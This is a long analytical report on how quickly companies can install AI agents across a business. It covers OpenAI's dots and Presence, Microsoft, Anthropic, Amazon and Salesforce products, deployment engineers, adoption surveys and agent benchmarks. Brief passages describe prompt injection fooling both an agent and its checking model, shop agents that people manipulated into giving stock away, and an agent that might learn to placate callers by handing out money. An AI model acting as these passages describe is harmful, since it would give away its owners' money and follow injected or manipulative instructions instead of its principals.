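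At launch, dots were available on two of OpenAI's more expensive plans, Pro and Business Premium. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described Enterprise access as a beta that was off by default. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a reporter that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people used them. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), efficiency improvements later let OpenAI offer dots to more subscribers.

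OpenAI took 50 days to switch dots from off by default to on by default. Administrators at Enterprise customers got a preview on 4 November, and Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026) warned them to review their settings before the preview ended on 18 November, when the default changed. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that dots were available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and both Business plans and were "enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise".

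### Why the default is close to one click

OpenAI has gone further than Wells predicted in one respect. If a company already had ChatGPT Enterprise and its administrators did nothing, its employees gained access to dots on 18 November without the chief executive having to click anything. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as agents "built to handle everything", which is about as broad a promise as "superintelligence across the business".

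But OpenAI only switched on permission to create dots. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) explains that each member has to create their own. The member then gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do on its own. If this takes 20 minutes per person, a company with 2,000 employees will spend about 670 hours on it. That is not much time for a large company, but all 2,000 employees have to do the setup separately.

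It was also possible only because these customers had already done the earlier work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise admin quickstart* recommends that, before inviting many users, a new customer decide such things as how employees will sign in, how to divide them into groups, how long to keep data and which members should use Work.

Administrators then choose the apps. OpenAI Academy's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that turning on an app makes it available to selected users or roles. For the customer-support program Zendesk, each member must also connect their own account. Since 15 October, administrators have been able to change the settings of 25 plugins at once, so a company with 40 programs could approve them all in two batches, though deciding who should have which ones would take longer.

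A company that isn't yet a customer has to buy ChatGPT Enterprise first, through OpenAI's sales team. According to Beam, the reported terms are about $60 per employee per month, with a minimum of about 150 employees and payment a year in advance, so the smallest contract would cost about $108,000. Smaller firms can instead buy ChatGPT Business, which OpenAI sells to teams of 2 to 200 people, with dots included, from $20 per person per month. A firm of 50 could give everyone access for $12,000 a year, which fits Wells's view that small companies are easier to automate.

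Nobody outside OpenAI yet knows what dots will cost an Enterprise customer. They are free until 14 January 2027, after which OpenAI plans to charge flat rates that depend on the type of work. Digital Matters found no dollar prices on 19 November. Work that a dot hands to ChatGPT Work or Codex already costs extra. By Wells's deadline, Enterprise customers will have had about six weeks to decide whether their dots are worth paying for, so an early count of dots may reflect the free period more than their value.

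### What 2,000 personal agents leave out

A dot works for its owner, but a company's work is more than its employees' separate tasks. Suppose a supplier emails a purchasing manager that a contract will now renew on 1 March instead of 1 June. Her dot might notice the email and correct her calendar. But the finance director, who has to find the money three months earlier, and the lawyer, who had hoped to renegotiate in April, have their own dots, which can't read the purchasing manager's inbox.

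Reynar raises the question of who else needs to know about a new renewal date. He writes for a company that sells workflow software, so he has an interest in finding a gap in OpenAI's product. But the gap follows from OpenAI's description of a dot as "an extension of you", because extensions of two different people can have conflicting goals, as the sales and finance agents did over the $40 price.

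OpenAI sells several features that people can share. Since 29 September, Enterprise customers have been able to create team tasks, which run on a schedule or when something happens in a connected program. Teammates can review the results and change the instructions, so the task does not depend on one employee. An administrator can also add ChatGPT to a Slack or Teams channel, write its instructions and choose which company tools it may use. In Space, a shared workspace, people and dots can use the same files.

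These features move ChatGPT towards a company AI harness, but each requires somebody to decide what a team shares. In its instructions for team tasks, OpenAI tells members to ask an administrator to set up the connections first. The purchasing manager's team could create a task that posts every new renewal date in a channel that finance and legal can read, but somebody would have to realise beforehand that this was necessary.

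OpenAI also previewed a Decisions API at DevDay for narrow, repetitive choices. Scribner (2026) explains in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* that a business supplies a fixed set of outcomes, such as approving or rejecting a request, and the AI selects one. A shop could use it for its $40 refunds. The model could still pick the wrong outcome, but it could not pick one the shop had not supplied.

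The vendors offer less feedback on results. OpenAI's analytics for administrators cover usage and adoption, benchmarks, and employee surveys. An administrator can see that the support department uses agents every day and likes them, but to find out whether customers stayed longer, the company has to combine those figures with its own records.

### Specialist dots

On its launch page for dots, OpenAI also introduced specialist dots, which an organisation sets up for particular roles. A firm might create one to chase overdue invoices for the whole finance department, whereas a personal dot would chase only its owner's. Specialist dots are closer than personal dots to Wells's picture of an agent for each function.

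The firm has to write a job description for each specialist dot. For a dot that handles overdue invoices, somebody would need to choose which accounts it can see, how many days it waits before the first reminder, and whether it may offer a customer more time. Each dot also needs its own agent identity. OpenAI plans to bring specialist dots to Agent 365, Microsoft's registry of agents.

Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that users will soon be able to control several personal dots. If every employee in the company of 2,000 ran three, there would be 6,000 agents, and two of them would be more likely to pursue the same invoice.

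The launch page has one button for creating a dot and another for contacting the sales team. An individual can start alone, but a business that wants agents for its departments probably needs to talk to sales.

### Controls and early faults

OpenAI lets administrators control which members may use dots, what the dots' computers can do, which apps they connect to and how they exchange messages. Within those limits, owners can write their own rules. For example, an account manager might tell her dot never to email a customer without asking her. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a protected workspace for each dot and a separate check before it acts.

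The separate check could catch a prompt injection that worked on the dot, but if the check is a second model that reads the same text, the injection might work on it too. The read-only tools limit the harm a dot can do while it looks for work, although a false statement it reads then could still affect what it proposes later.

Ortiz reports that Dots can now also use programs that have no connector, by signing in to their websites with logins stored in ChatGPT's password manager or in 1Password. This removes a good deal of setup, because a company would not have to wait for every small supplier to build an MCP server. But an agent that signs in with an employee's password has that employee's access, and the website may be unable to tell the agent from the employee.

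Dan Shipper, who runs the publication Every, tried dots for several days before the launch. In *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026), he calls the version he tested "too buggy for me to recommend now". He often had trouble with permissions and lost messages, and his dot frequently failed to connect to the browser inside ChatGPT. He and the dot also got confused about whether it should work on its own computer, in his browser or in a separate conversation it was managing.

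Shipper still used it more than any other part of ChatGPT. It sorted his email and Slack messages, and it warned him that a new flight would clash with a meeting request he hadn't read. He expected OpenAI to fix many of the faults within a week or two, and Ortiz describes the reception since then as generally positive. The review is therefore weak evidence about dots in December, but it suggests that permissions were difficult even for one enthusiastic user who could approve everything himself.

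### Microsoft's Copilot and Autopilot

Microsoft starts from a different position because many companies already keep their email, documents and meetings in its programs. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company*, most attention to agents has gone to individual users, and Microsoft is now aiming at whole organisations. Microsoft announced or released several parts of that plan at its Ignite conference on 17 November.

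Home, a new starting page for the Copilot assistant, went on general sale that day. It has one box for all requests. An employee can ask a quick question in Chat or hand a longer job to Cowork, and Copilot suggests moving from one to the other. It also chooses a model for each task, although employees may pick an OpenAI or Anthropic model themselves if company policy allows. Spataro also announced plugins and skills for sales, service, finance and legal teams.

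Autopilot may be closer to what Wells described. Microsoft introduced it on 25 September along with Home. Spataro divides work into asking questions, handing tasks off, building things and following through until they are done, and Autopilot appears to be meant for the last. At Ignite, Microsoft began releasing it to customers in its Frontier program, which gives selected organisations early access and is unrelated to OpenAI's product of the same name. It was still a trial, and most chief executives could not yet buy it.

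The rest of the system comes in separate pieces. Microsoft IQ supplies the shared knowledge, and Agent 365 supplies the registry and controls. Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) sorts the announcements by what a customer must pay for. Some work with ordinary Microsoft 365 plans, and others need Copilot, Agent 365 or E7. E7 is a bundle that includes Copilot and Agent 365, and Microsoft launched it in May at $99 per employee per month.

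An existing Microsoft customer could plausibly buy nearly all the parts of a company AI harness as a single bundle, without moving any documents. The customer would still have to connect programs that Microsoft doesn't own, correct the agreed definitions in its data, and write approval rules. Microsoft's advantage is greatest at a law firm whose work is mostly emails and Word documents, and smaller at a factory, where the important records may be in software that Microsoft knows nothing about.

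### Anthropic, Amazon and Kylon

Anthropic sells its Claude models to businesses together with software for using them. Cowork, which it released as a preview in January 2026, lets Claude carry out office tasks with a person's files and programs. Later that month Anthropic added plugins for work such as sales, finance and law, and in February it let companies run private collections of plugins for their staff. A finance department can edit its plugin to match its procedures.

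Some offices get Claude through Microsoft, which built Copilot Cowork with Anthropic's technology. Employees who use it may never visit an Anthropic page. This is good business for Anthropic, but it leaves Microsoft in charge of customers' records and permissions.

Amazon Quick Suite, which came out in October 2025, helps office staff search company data, produce reports and automate routine tasks. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which went on general sale the same month, offers developers separate services for running agents, storing their memory, giving them identities and connecting them to tools. It works with models from several companies.

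AgentCore covers most of the technical parts of a harness, but a company's engineers have to assemble them. Like OpenAI's Agents API, it is the kind of kit that doesn't meet the weak reading of the prediction. Kits still matter, because another vendor could use one to build the finished product. A small software company no longer has to create its own system for pausing a long task or storing an agent's credentials.

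Kylon launched a "company harness" in October 2026, less than two months after Wells's post. Merket used almost the same term to explain the prediction, so at least one vendor now presents the harness itself as the product. Whether the product satisfies even the weak reading also depends on who can buy it, how much of a company it covers and how Kylon describes the installation.

### Who controls the layer

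The company whose software coordinates the agents has a valuable position because it can influence which model does the work and learns which tasks succeed. Model vendors want this position, and so do the companies whose business software already holds the records.

OpenAI's main argument is that its harness can work on one task across software from different companies. An account manager's work may involve Salesforce, Gmail, a billing program and a supplier's website, and no single business software company controls all four. OpenAI can also train a model and design its harness together, which may make long tasks more reliable.

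The owner of the business software can reply that the records, permissions and definitions are its own, and that it can limit access to them. Salesforce did this in May 2025, when it changed the terms of Slack, which it owns, to stop outside companies from copying and storing messages in bulk. Some vendors of company search had relied on such copies. A dot that reads one conversation at its owner's request is a different case, but the change showed that either side can end a connector.

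Salesforce also sells its own agents, called Agentforce, which it introduced in 2024. They use the customer records in Salesforce and follow its permissions. A company that already manages its sales there could write instructions for an agent, choose which actions it may take, and let it answer routine enquiries. The company would need other connections for work outside Salesforce, such as fixing the fault in the checkout page.

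Yet Salesforce and OpenAI also cooperate. On 2 December, OpenAI announced that sales, marketing and revenue teams could do more of their Salesforce work in ChatGPT and delegate ongoing tasks to dots. The customer's existing Salesforce permissions and controls still apply. If an account manager's dot detected that the architecture firm's discount was about to end and proposed an extension, she would see the proposal in ChatGPT, but Salesforce would hold the record and could block any change she wasn't allowed to make.

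This division suits both companies for now. OpenAI gains the place where people start their work, and Salesforce keeps the database they still need. It is less convenient for customers, who may need records from both companies to find out why a discount changed. The division may also be unstable, because if employees stop opening Salesforce, customers may question paying for a licence for each of them, and Salesforce could respond by charging for agents' access.

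OpenAI is developing business software of its own. Shipper describes Space and its document, spreadsheet and slide programs as a replacement for Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. He found that a dot edits documents in Space without the delay he saw when it used Google Docs through a browser. OpenAI also runs a beta marketplace where large customers can spend part of the money they have committed to OpenAI on other companies' software.

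Microsoft and Google have both models and business software. Microsoft offers rival models inside Copilot, which suggests it expects customers to find the shared records, not the model, hardest to leave. Companies that run almost entirely on one vendor's programs may therefore be the first to get something like a one-step installation. A company that uses Salesforce for sales, SAP for accounts and Google for documents would need all three vendors to keep their connections open to the same harness.

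### The products compared

The table compares the main products on the five things a company AI harness has to supply. The entries for goals are the most alike because all of these products let somebody tell an agent what to do, which is much easier than choosing between departments that want different things.

| Product | Knowledge | Tools | Permissions | Goals | Feedback on results | Left to the customer |
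|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Frontier | Shared business data | Connected company systems | Identity for each agent | Per agent | Evaluation tools | Negotiate a contract, connect data, design agents |
| ChatGPT Enterprise with dots | Connected apps, each owner's preferences | Over 4,000 apps, a cloud computer | Administrators' limits, owners' rules | Per person or team task | Usage figures and surveys | Create each dot, connect apps, set goals and limits |
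| Gemini Enterprise | Search across connected programs | Google's agents and the company's own | Central controls, access rights from connected programs | Per agent or request | Mainly usage figures | Connect data, admit staff, build agents |
| Microsoft Copilot with Agent 365 | Microsoft IQ | Microsoft 365, plugins for departments | Agent 365 | Per task or agent | Analytics in preview | Buy licences, connect other programs, write approval rules |
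| Claude with Cowork | Files and connected apps | Plugins for roles | Administrators' and users' settings | Per task | Mainly usage figures | Adapt plugins, connect programs |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Whatever developers connect | Whatever developers connect | Identity service | Written by developers | Monitoring tools | Build the agents and the application |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Customer records | Actions in Salesforce and connected programs | Salesforce permissions | Per agent | Figures on agents' work | Tidy records, write instructions, connect other departments |

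## What installing agents in a company involves

OpenAI Presence is a useful example of how a company installs agents, because OpenAI has published the steps. The product runs agents that deal with customers or employees by voice or chat. OpenAI launched it on 22 July 2026, a month before Wells's prediction.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI Presence* (2026), each installation starts with one job, such as resolving billing problems or handling employees' IT requests. OpenAI's engineers or a partner firm lead the work, and customers cannot install Presence themselves. Access depends partly on how much capacity those engineers and partners have, according to OpenAI's help page for Presence.

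### From one job to a working agent

Suppose a broadband company gets 10,000 calls a month about bills and wants an agent to answer them. It first has to define the job and what counts as success. Software could sort last year's calls by subject and find that 3,000 a month concern late fees, but the company would still have to decide what it wants from those calls. An agent that politely refuses every request will score well if the aim is short calls and badly if the aim is to keep customers.

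The agent then needs connections only to the billing system and the customer accounts. A coding agent can probably write most of the software for these connections, but whoever is responsible for the billing system still has to allow the access.

Policies are harder. A model could draft them from the staff manual and recordings of past calls, but when the two conflict, as they do on the refund limits, a manager has to choose between them.

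Security, privacy and legal reviews follow. An agent can save the reviewers a good deal of time by listing which data the system reads and where that data goes, but somebody at the company still has to accept the risk.

Testing is the easiest step to automate. Presence runs simulated conversations, including rare and risky ones, and grades whether the agent reached the right outcome, followed the policy and used its tools correctly. Software could run thousands of these conversations overnight, but the company has to set the pass mark. Like an approval rule, the pass mark depends on how much harm an error would do.

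The company also decides when a person takes over from the agent, perhaps whenever a caller mentions illness or threatens to sue. Software can recognise most such calls, but people have to answer them, so the rule determines how many support staff the company needs and at what hours.

Finally, the agent starts work under close monitoring, and the company gives it more authority as the results come in. It might let the agent waive $10 fees in the first month and $50 fees in the third. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviews the conversations that went badly and proposes changes, which staff test against the current version and then approve. A company could also automate the approval, but the agent might then gradually learn to placate callers by giving money away.

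OpenAI warns that an agent does not become ready for real use "simply by ingesting documents". OpenAI runs its English-language phone line on Presence and says the agent resolves 75% of issues without a person. It also says that changes from Codex cut handovers to staff by 15 percentage points in ten days. These are OpenAI's figures about its own product, and it does not define a resolved issue, so a caller who gave up might count as one. Outside customers had less to report at the launch, when PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unveils Product to Hone AI Voice and Chat Agents* (2026) described the banking group BBVA, SoftBank and the insurer IAG as using Presence to explore different forms of customer service.

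### Forward deployed engineers

Forward deployed engineers lead these installations. They are software engineers who work for the vendor but inside the customer's business, where they build the product into its systems. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) traces the role to the data-analysis company Palantir and reports that job postings for it rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) puts the pay at more than $188,000 a year.

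On 22 October 2026, OpenAI published *What forward deployed engineering means at OpenAI*, an essay by Colin Jarvis, who started the company's forward deployed engineering team in early 2025. 华尔街见闻 published the whole essay in Chinese as *在OpenAI当FDE是什么体验？*. Jarvis's largest example is a semiconductor company that wanted AI to help check its chip designs, which can take up 70% of the work on a project. In mid-2025 OpenAI sent about 15 engineers, some of whom had joined only days earlier and had never worked on chips. They sat with the customer's staff, learned chip design in their spare time and built a separate harness for each of more than a dozen uses. Within three to six months, all of these were in production with early users. Jarvis reports that one kind of test took about 48% less time to write, and that some debugging fell from weeks to hours.

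Pay alone for 15 engineers at $188,000 a year comes to $705,000 to $1.4 million over three to six months. A large chipmaker can easily justify that, but a firm of 50 people can't. The supply of engineers is also a limit. Jarvis told the newsletter Engineering Leadership in August that OpenAI wants to keep its internal team relatively small and expand the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate business that helps customers integrate its products. The newsletter put the Deployment Company at about 200 people. Even if all of them were engineers, they could finish only 27 to 53 projects as big as the chip project in a year. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (2026) mentions work with more than 1 million businesses. Most projects are presumably smaller, but the gap is wide enough to give OpenAI a strong commercial reason to make installation automatic.

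Jarvis wants that as well. The essay argues that engineers who do their job properly make themselves redundant every few months, and that the next customer with the same problem should not need them. This is close to Wells's view of where installation is heading, but the timing differs, because the engineers become redundant only for problems they have already solved and then move on to harder ones.

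Another of Jarvis's projects counts against Wells's premise that models were already good enough. A telecommunications company wanted voice agents for its support calls, but OpenAI's model scored only about 60% on the most important test. A connector wouldn't have fixed that, so OpenAI's researchers had to improve the model itself, which took six months and raised the score above 90%. Later customers get the better model without the wait, so this objection to his premise is weaker now, at least for phone calls.

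Vendors' spending suggests that they expect to need engineers for some time. On the day of Wells's post, TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* listed a $1 billion investment by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in an organisation that will place thousands of engineers with customers. Engineers from OpenAI's Deployment Company help Frontier customers design and run their agents. Anthropic and two investment firms formed Ode, which has about 160 engineers and is part of a $1.5 billion joint venture, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Companies would be unlikely to build organisations this large for work they expected customers to be able to do by pressing a button by February. They could still be wrong about how fast their products will improve.

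### HP and other installations

HP was one of the first large companies to adopt OpenAI Frontier. It began testing the platform in February 2026 and announced on 28 June, nearly five months after Frontier's launch, that it would extend the platform across the business. HP says it used the testing period to examine Frontier's technical capabilities, security and fit with its existing systems.

The published results come from small groups. In OpenAI's account of its partnership with HP (2026), one engineer used OpenAI's models to get through 122 pull requests (proposed code changes) across 43 projects within weeks. Security staff fixed several bugs in a day and thought the work might otherwise have taken up to a month. OpenAI also gives a "directional estimate" that the security team gained about 82 hours a week, roughly two full-time employees' time. This is a modest gain for a company that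 operates in more than 180 countries, and some of it came from ChatGPT, which HP could have used without Frontier.

HP's company-wide rollout was still a plan. HP wants agents to help the more than 100,000 partners that use its online portal, and to diagnose crashes and Wi-Fi faults on customers' computers. CIO Dive reports that the two companies intend to develop agents together for customer support, employee productivity and software development. HP said it would refine the uses and add others during the rollout. Neither company gave an end date or a figure for the return on HP's spending.

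An accounting project has produced more results, although it covers only one kind of work. OpenAI's engineers worked with the holding company Thrive Holdings to build a tax system for the accounting group Crete. Jarvis reports that the system processed 7,000 tax returns during the pilot and that the same number of staff completed about 50% more work. No outsider has checked the 50% figure, and a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes, such as clients with simpler taxes.

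Rental property was one of the hardest parts. The team needed six weeks of engineering and review by accountants to reach 90% precision and recall on it. Precision is the share of the system's entries that are right, and recall is the share of the necessary entries it finds. On a return that needs 20 such entries, the system would miss two on average, so an accountant still has to read the return. The team found patterns it could reuse on other complicated forms.

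Vendors' accounts can also make AI agents look responsible for savings that came from elsewhere. Jarvis mentions that the farm-machinery maker John Deere has a sprayer that can cut chemical use by up to 70%. That reduction comes from cameras and software that recognise weeds. OpenAI's models only advise farmers on how to set up the machine and get more out of it.

### How many companies use agents

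Published estimates of business AI use run from 17% to 78%, mainly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. The official US figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a supplement to the same survey. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared Census data with a survey by its Atlanta branch. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) and *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) report surveys of executives by academic teams. The only estimate here of agent use comes from CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, and was reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

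| Source | Sample | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US businesses, December 2025 to May 2026 | Any recent use of AI | 17–20% of firms |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US businesses, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in a business function | 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment |
| Federal Reserve, citing the Atlanta survey | US firms, November 2025 | Use of AI | 78%, weighted by employment |
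| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% of firms |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Nearly 750 US executives, mostly chief financial officers | The firm has invested in AI | More than half |
| Digital Commerce 360, citing CrewAI | 500 senior executives, early 2026 | The organisation already uses agents | 65% |

Poleg explains in *Firms using AI* that the Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the last two weeks, so even a florist who had ChatGPT write one advertisement would count. The Bureau broadened the question in November 2025, and Poleg warns against reading the resulting jump in reported use as growth.

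Weighting by employment raises the figures because large firms use AI more. If nine firms with 10 employees each don't use AI and one firm with 910 employees does, then 10% of firms use it but 91% of employees work for a firm that does. In the Census data, weighting raises the share from 18% to 32%. The Atlanta survey's 78% is also weighted by employment, so weighting cannot explain the gap between 32% and 78%. Differences in which firms answered and how the questions were worded must account for most of it.

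These headline figures don't distinguish a firm with one AI tool in marketing from one with agents working in every department. The Census evidence points towards the first, as Modern Distribution Management's *Census* describes use as heavily concentrated in larger firms and specific functions.

CrewAI's 65% at least concerns agents, but it probably overstates how widespread they are, because CrewAI surveyed large enterprises and benefits from a high number. In the same survey, 81% described adoption as fully scaled or actively expanding, more than the share who said they used agents at all, so some respondents must have been counting plans. Agents in use also tend to have limited authority. In a survey of teams reported by PPC Land, only 4% let agents act without any human approval.

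The official figures have risen slowly. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, described by TechInformed, compares the AI use businesses expected with their actual use six months later. Their expectations were too high in late 2023 but had become accurate by the last quarter of 2025, when just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months. Just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The most recent expectations in the Census Bureau's analysis, from the months up to May, were between 20% and 23%. Businesses were therefore not preparing for a sudden change, although they could hardly have planned for a product that did not exist yet.

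### What companies have gained

Nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. More than two-thirds used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

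Baslandze and colleagues do find gains in labour productivity, which vary by sector. The two results can both be true. If nine firms gain nothing and the tenth gains 10%, the average gain is 1%, even though nine of the ten executives truthfully report no effect.

Both surveys cover AI in general, and most of the products in the previous section are too recent to have affected the answers. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* dates the four-country study's responses to November 2025 through January 2026, before Frontier or dots existed. The surveys are therefore good evidence that chatbots and earlier tools had changed little at most firms, but they provide little evidence about company-wide agents. There is no comparable official or academic figure for the return on such agents.

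Staff training may explain some of the variation between firms. Kahn (2026), in *For big companies seeking ROI from AI, people matter more than models*, reports that 57% of companies in the top fifth of an index by the software company ServiceNow were investing in AI training for employees, compared with 4% of the rest. ServiceNow sells AI products, and if training counts towards a company's score, the gap is partly circular. But the pattern fits the billing example, where the company would have to teach staff to judge test results, take over difficult calls and approve changes, however quickly it installed the agent.

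### How much of the setup agents can do

Agents are already taking over part of the engineers' work. Some time after the chip project began, one of OpenAI's engineers rebuilt an application around Codex, and the team then moved the other uses onto the same harness. This removed about 90% of the custom code in each project. To give another team the same tools, the engineers may now need only to swap the connectors and build new tests, and they have packaged instructions that let Codex help with the tests. In one case from August 2026, installation took two months for the first team and one day for the second.

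That is the most encouraging published figure for Wells's prediction, but it comes from one unnamed example chosen by the vendor. The second team could also follow the first, an advantage a new customer would lack. By then the purpose of the system was clear, and the company had presumably settled most questions about security and data.

The size of the saving depends on how similar a company's departments are. If a company has one group of engineers and 20 departments that are all alike, installation takes two months for the first department and one day for each of the other 19, or less than three months in total. If the departments fall into five types, each type needs its own two-month start, and the total is about ten and a half months. If no two are alike, the total is 40 months. Five groups of engineers working in parallel could finish the five types in a little over two months, but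 the company's lawyers and security staff would then have to review five systems at once.

First installations have become faster too. The chip project took three to six months in 2025, and the August example took two months. The comparison is rough because the projects were different. If the time fell by the same proportion again, a first installation would take three to six weeks.

Faster coding doesn't reduce the time people spend on decisions. Suppose a two-month installation takes 40 working days, with 25 spent writing and testing software and 15 spent on reviews and disagreements about policy. If agents did all the software work in a day, the installation would still take 16 working days. To shorten it further, the company would have to decide faster or accept somebody else's decisions.

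A small business can realistically accept somebody else's decisions. A vendor that had already installed agents at 200 dental practices could offer the next one tested connectors to the usual booking and billing programs, and policies that the other 200 had found acceptable. Installation would then be much like the second team's, which took a single day. The owner could read the policies in an afternoon and accept them with one click. HP took almost five months to reach the equivalent decision, and its engineers still had to build the agents.

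## How well agents do whole jobs and run businesses

The strong reading of Wells's prediction requires agents to work dependably after a quick setup. The most direct test of whether they can is the Remote Labor Index, which consists mostly of projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. The best agent matched or beat the freelancer on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3% in November 2026.

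### Real projects and professional work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI collected, mainly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, its accompanying files, and the finished product the freelancer delivered. The work includes 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

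The agent receives the brief and the files but not the freelancer's product. Three people then compare the two products and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

The agents of October 2025 often failed in basic ways. Judges found poor quality in about 46% of their products, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos were far too short, such as one that lasted 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. The agents did best on sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts. The best agent completed projects worth $1,720, out of $143,991 for the whole set.

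Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the middle of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Over 13 months, the best score doubled about every three months. One more doubling would take it to 83% around Wells's deadline, but the remaining projects may well be the hardest.

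Better harnesses, the software around the models, produced part of this rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the first agents had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, each agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. This supports Wells's argument that harnesses were holding the models back.

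The same results also count against his premise that the models were already good enough. Fable 5 scored nearly twice Opus 4.8's 8.3%, even though the Center for AI Safety ran both in Claude Code with the same added tools. Fable 5 had a larger budget because its maker charges more for each word, but the difference between the models probably explains most of the gap.

That budget was up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable product could cost as much as $950 ($150 / 0.158), while the average freelancer's price was $633. At 41.3%, the maximum would fall to about $363. The buyer would also have to pay somebody to pick out the acceptable products, since a bad floor plan can look finished.

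### What the index leaves out

The index excludes physical work, projects that require talking with the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's position in search results. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score 100% and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

The index also leaves out the company itself, which is a larger omission for a chief executive. Each brief contains everything the agent needs, and Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks have no connection to a business's policies, processes or strategy. Much of the difficulty with the architecture firm's doubled invoice was finding the right contract, which the brief would include if the invoice were a task in the index.

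In another respect, the index is harder than most office work. The organisers chose projects that judges could assess by looking or listening, so the index includes a lot of video, design and 3D modelling, which models do less well than text. An accounts department might therefore get better results than 41.3% on routine tasks and worse on anything that depends on the company's history.

The standard of comparison is also rather high. The freelancers selected and sold examples of their own finished work, and another freelancer given the same brief might not always have matched that work. A typical professional's score is unknown but would probably be below 100%.

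Other tests more closely resemble office work. APEX-Agents uses tasks from banking, consulting and law, with the relevant documents hidden among files about other clients and projects. Its best score in February 2026 was 30%, by a model that is now several versions old. AutomationBench covers business workflows and, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, comes from the software company Zapier. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% on it, and Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%. The AI testing company Surge AI checks whether models can follow evidence through a professional's spreadsheet and answer questions about it. The top score on that test is 38.3%, by Gemini 4 Argon.

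These scores are not directly comparable, because each test has its own tasks and marking method. But the leading models fail around half or more of the tasks on all three tests with current results, including the two that involve no video or 3D modelling.

### Agents that run a shop

A business manager has to work out what needs doing as well as do it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early attempt to give an agent that job. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

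The agent, Claudius, lost money. The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their price, and that it had what the article calls an identity crisis. In the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, gave it software for keeping customer records, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic says weeks with a loss then largely disappeared. Claudius still made legal errors, and people could still manipulate it. Because the models and tools changed together, the experiment can't show which made the shop profitable.

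A machine that Andon Labs helped to set up for The Wall Street Journal did worse. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters manipulated its agent into giving away the entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. Journalists looking for a story are more determined than most customers, but an online shop would eventually attract people like them.

These experiments grew from vending machines into stores and cafés within about a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The agents make the decisions, and people do the physical work.

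At Andon Market in San Francisco, the owners gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. They seem to have been right. A reporter who visited for SFGate in September found that the store had no customers and was losing money fast.

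In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written and somebody had to remind it. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that the case illustrates how agents struggle to act without a direct prompt. If a manager notices persistent lateness only when someone asks about it, that person is still doing part of the manager's job.

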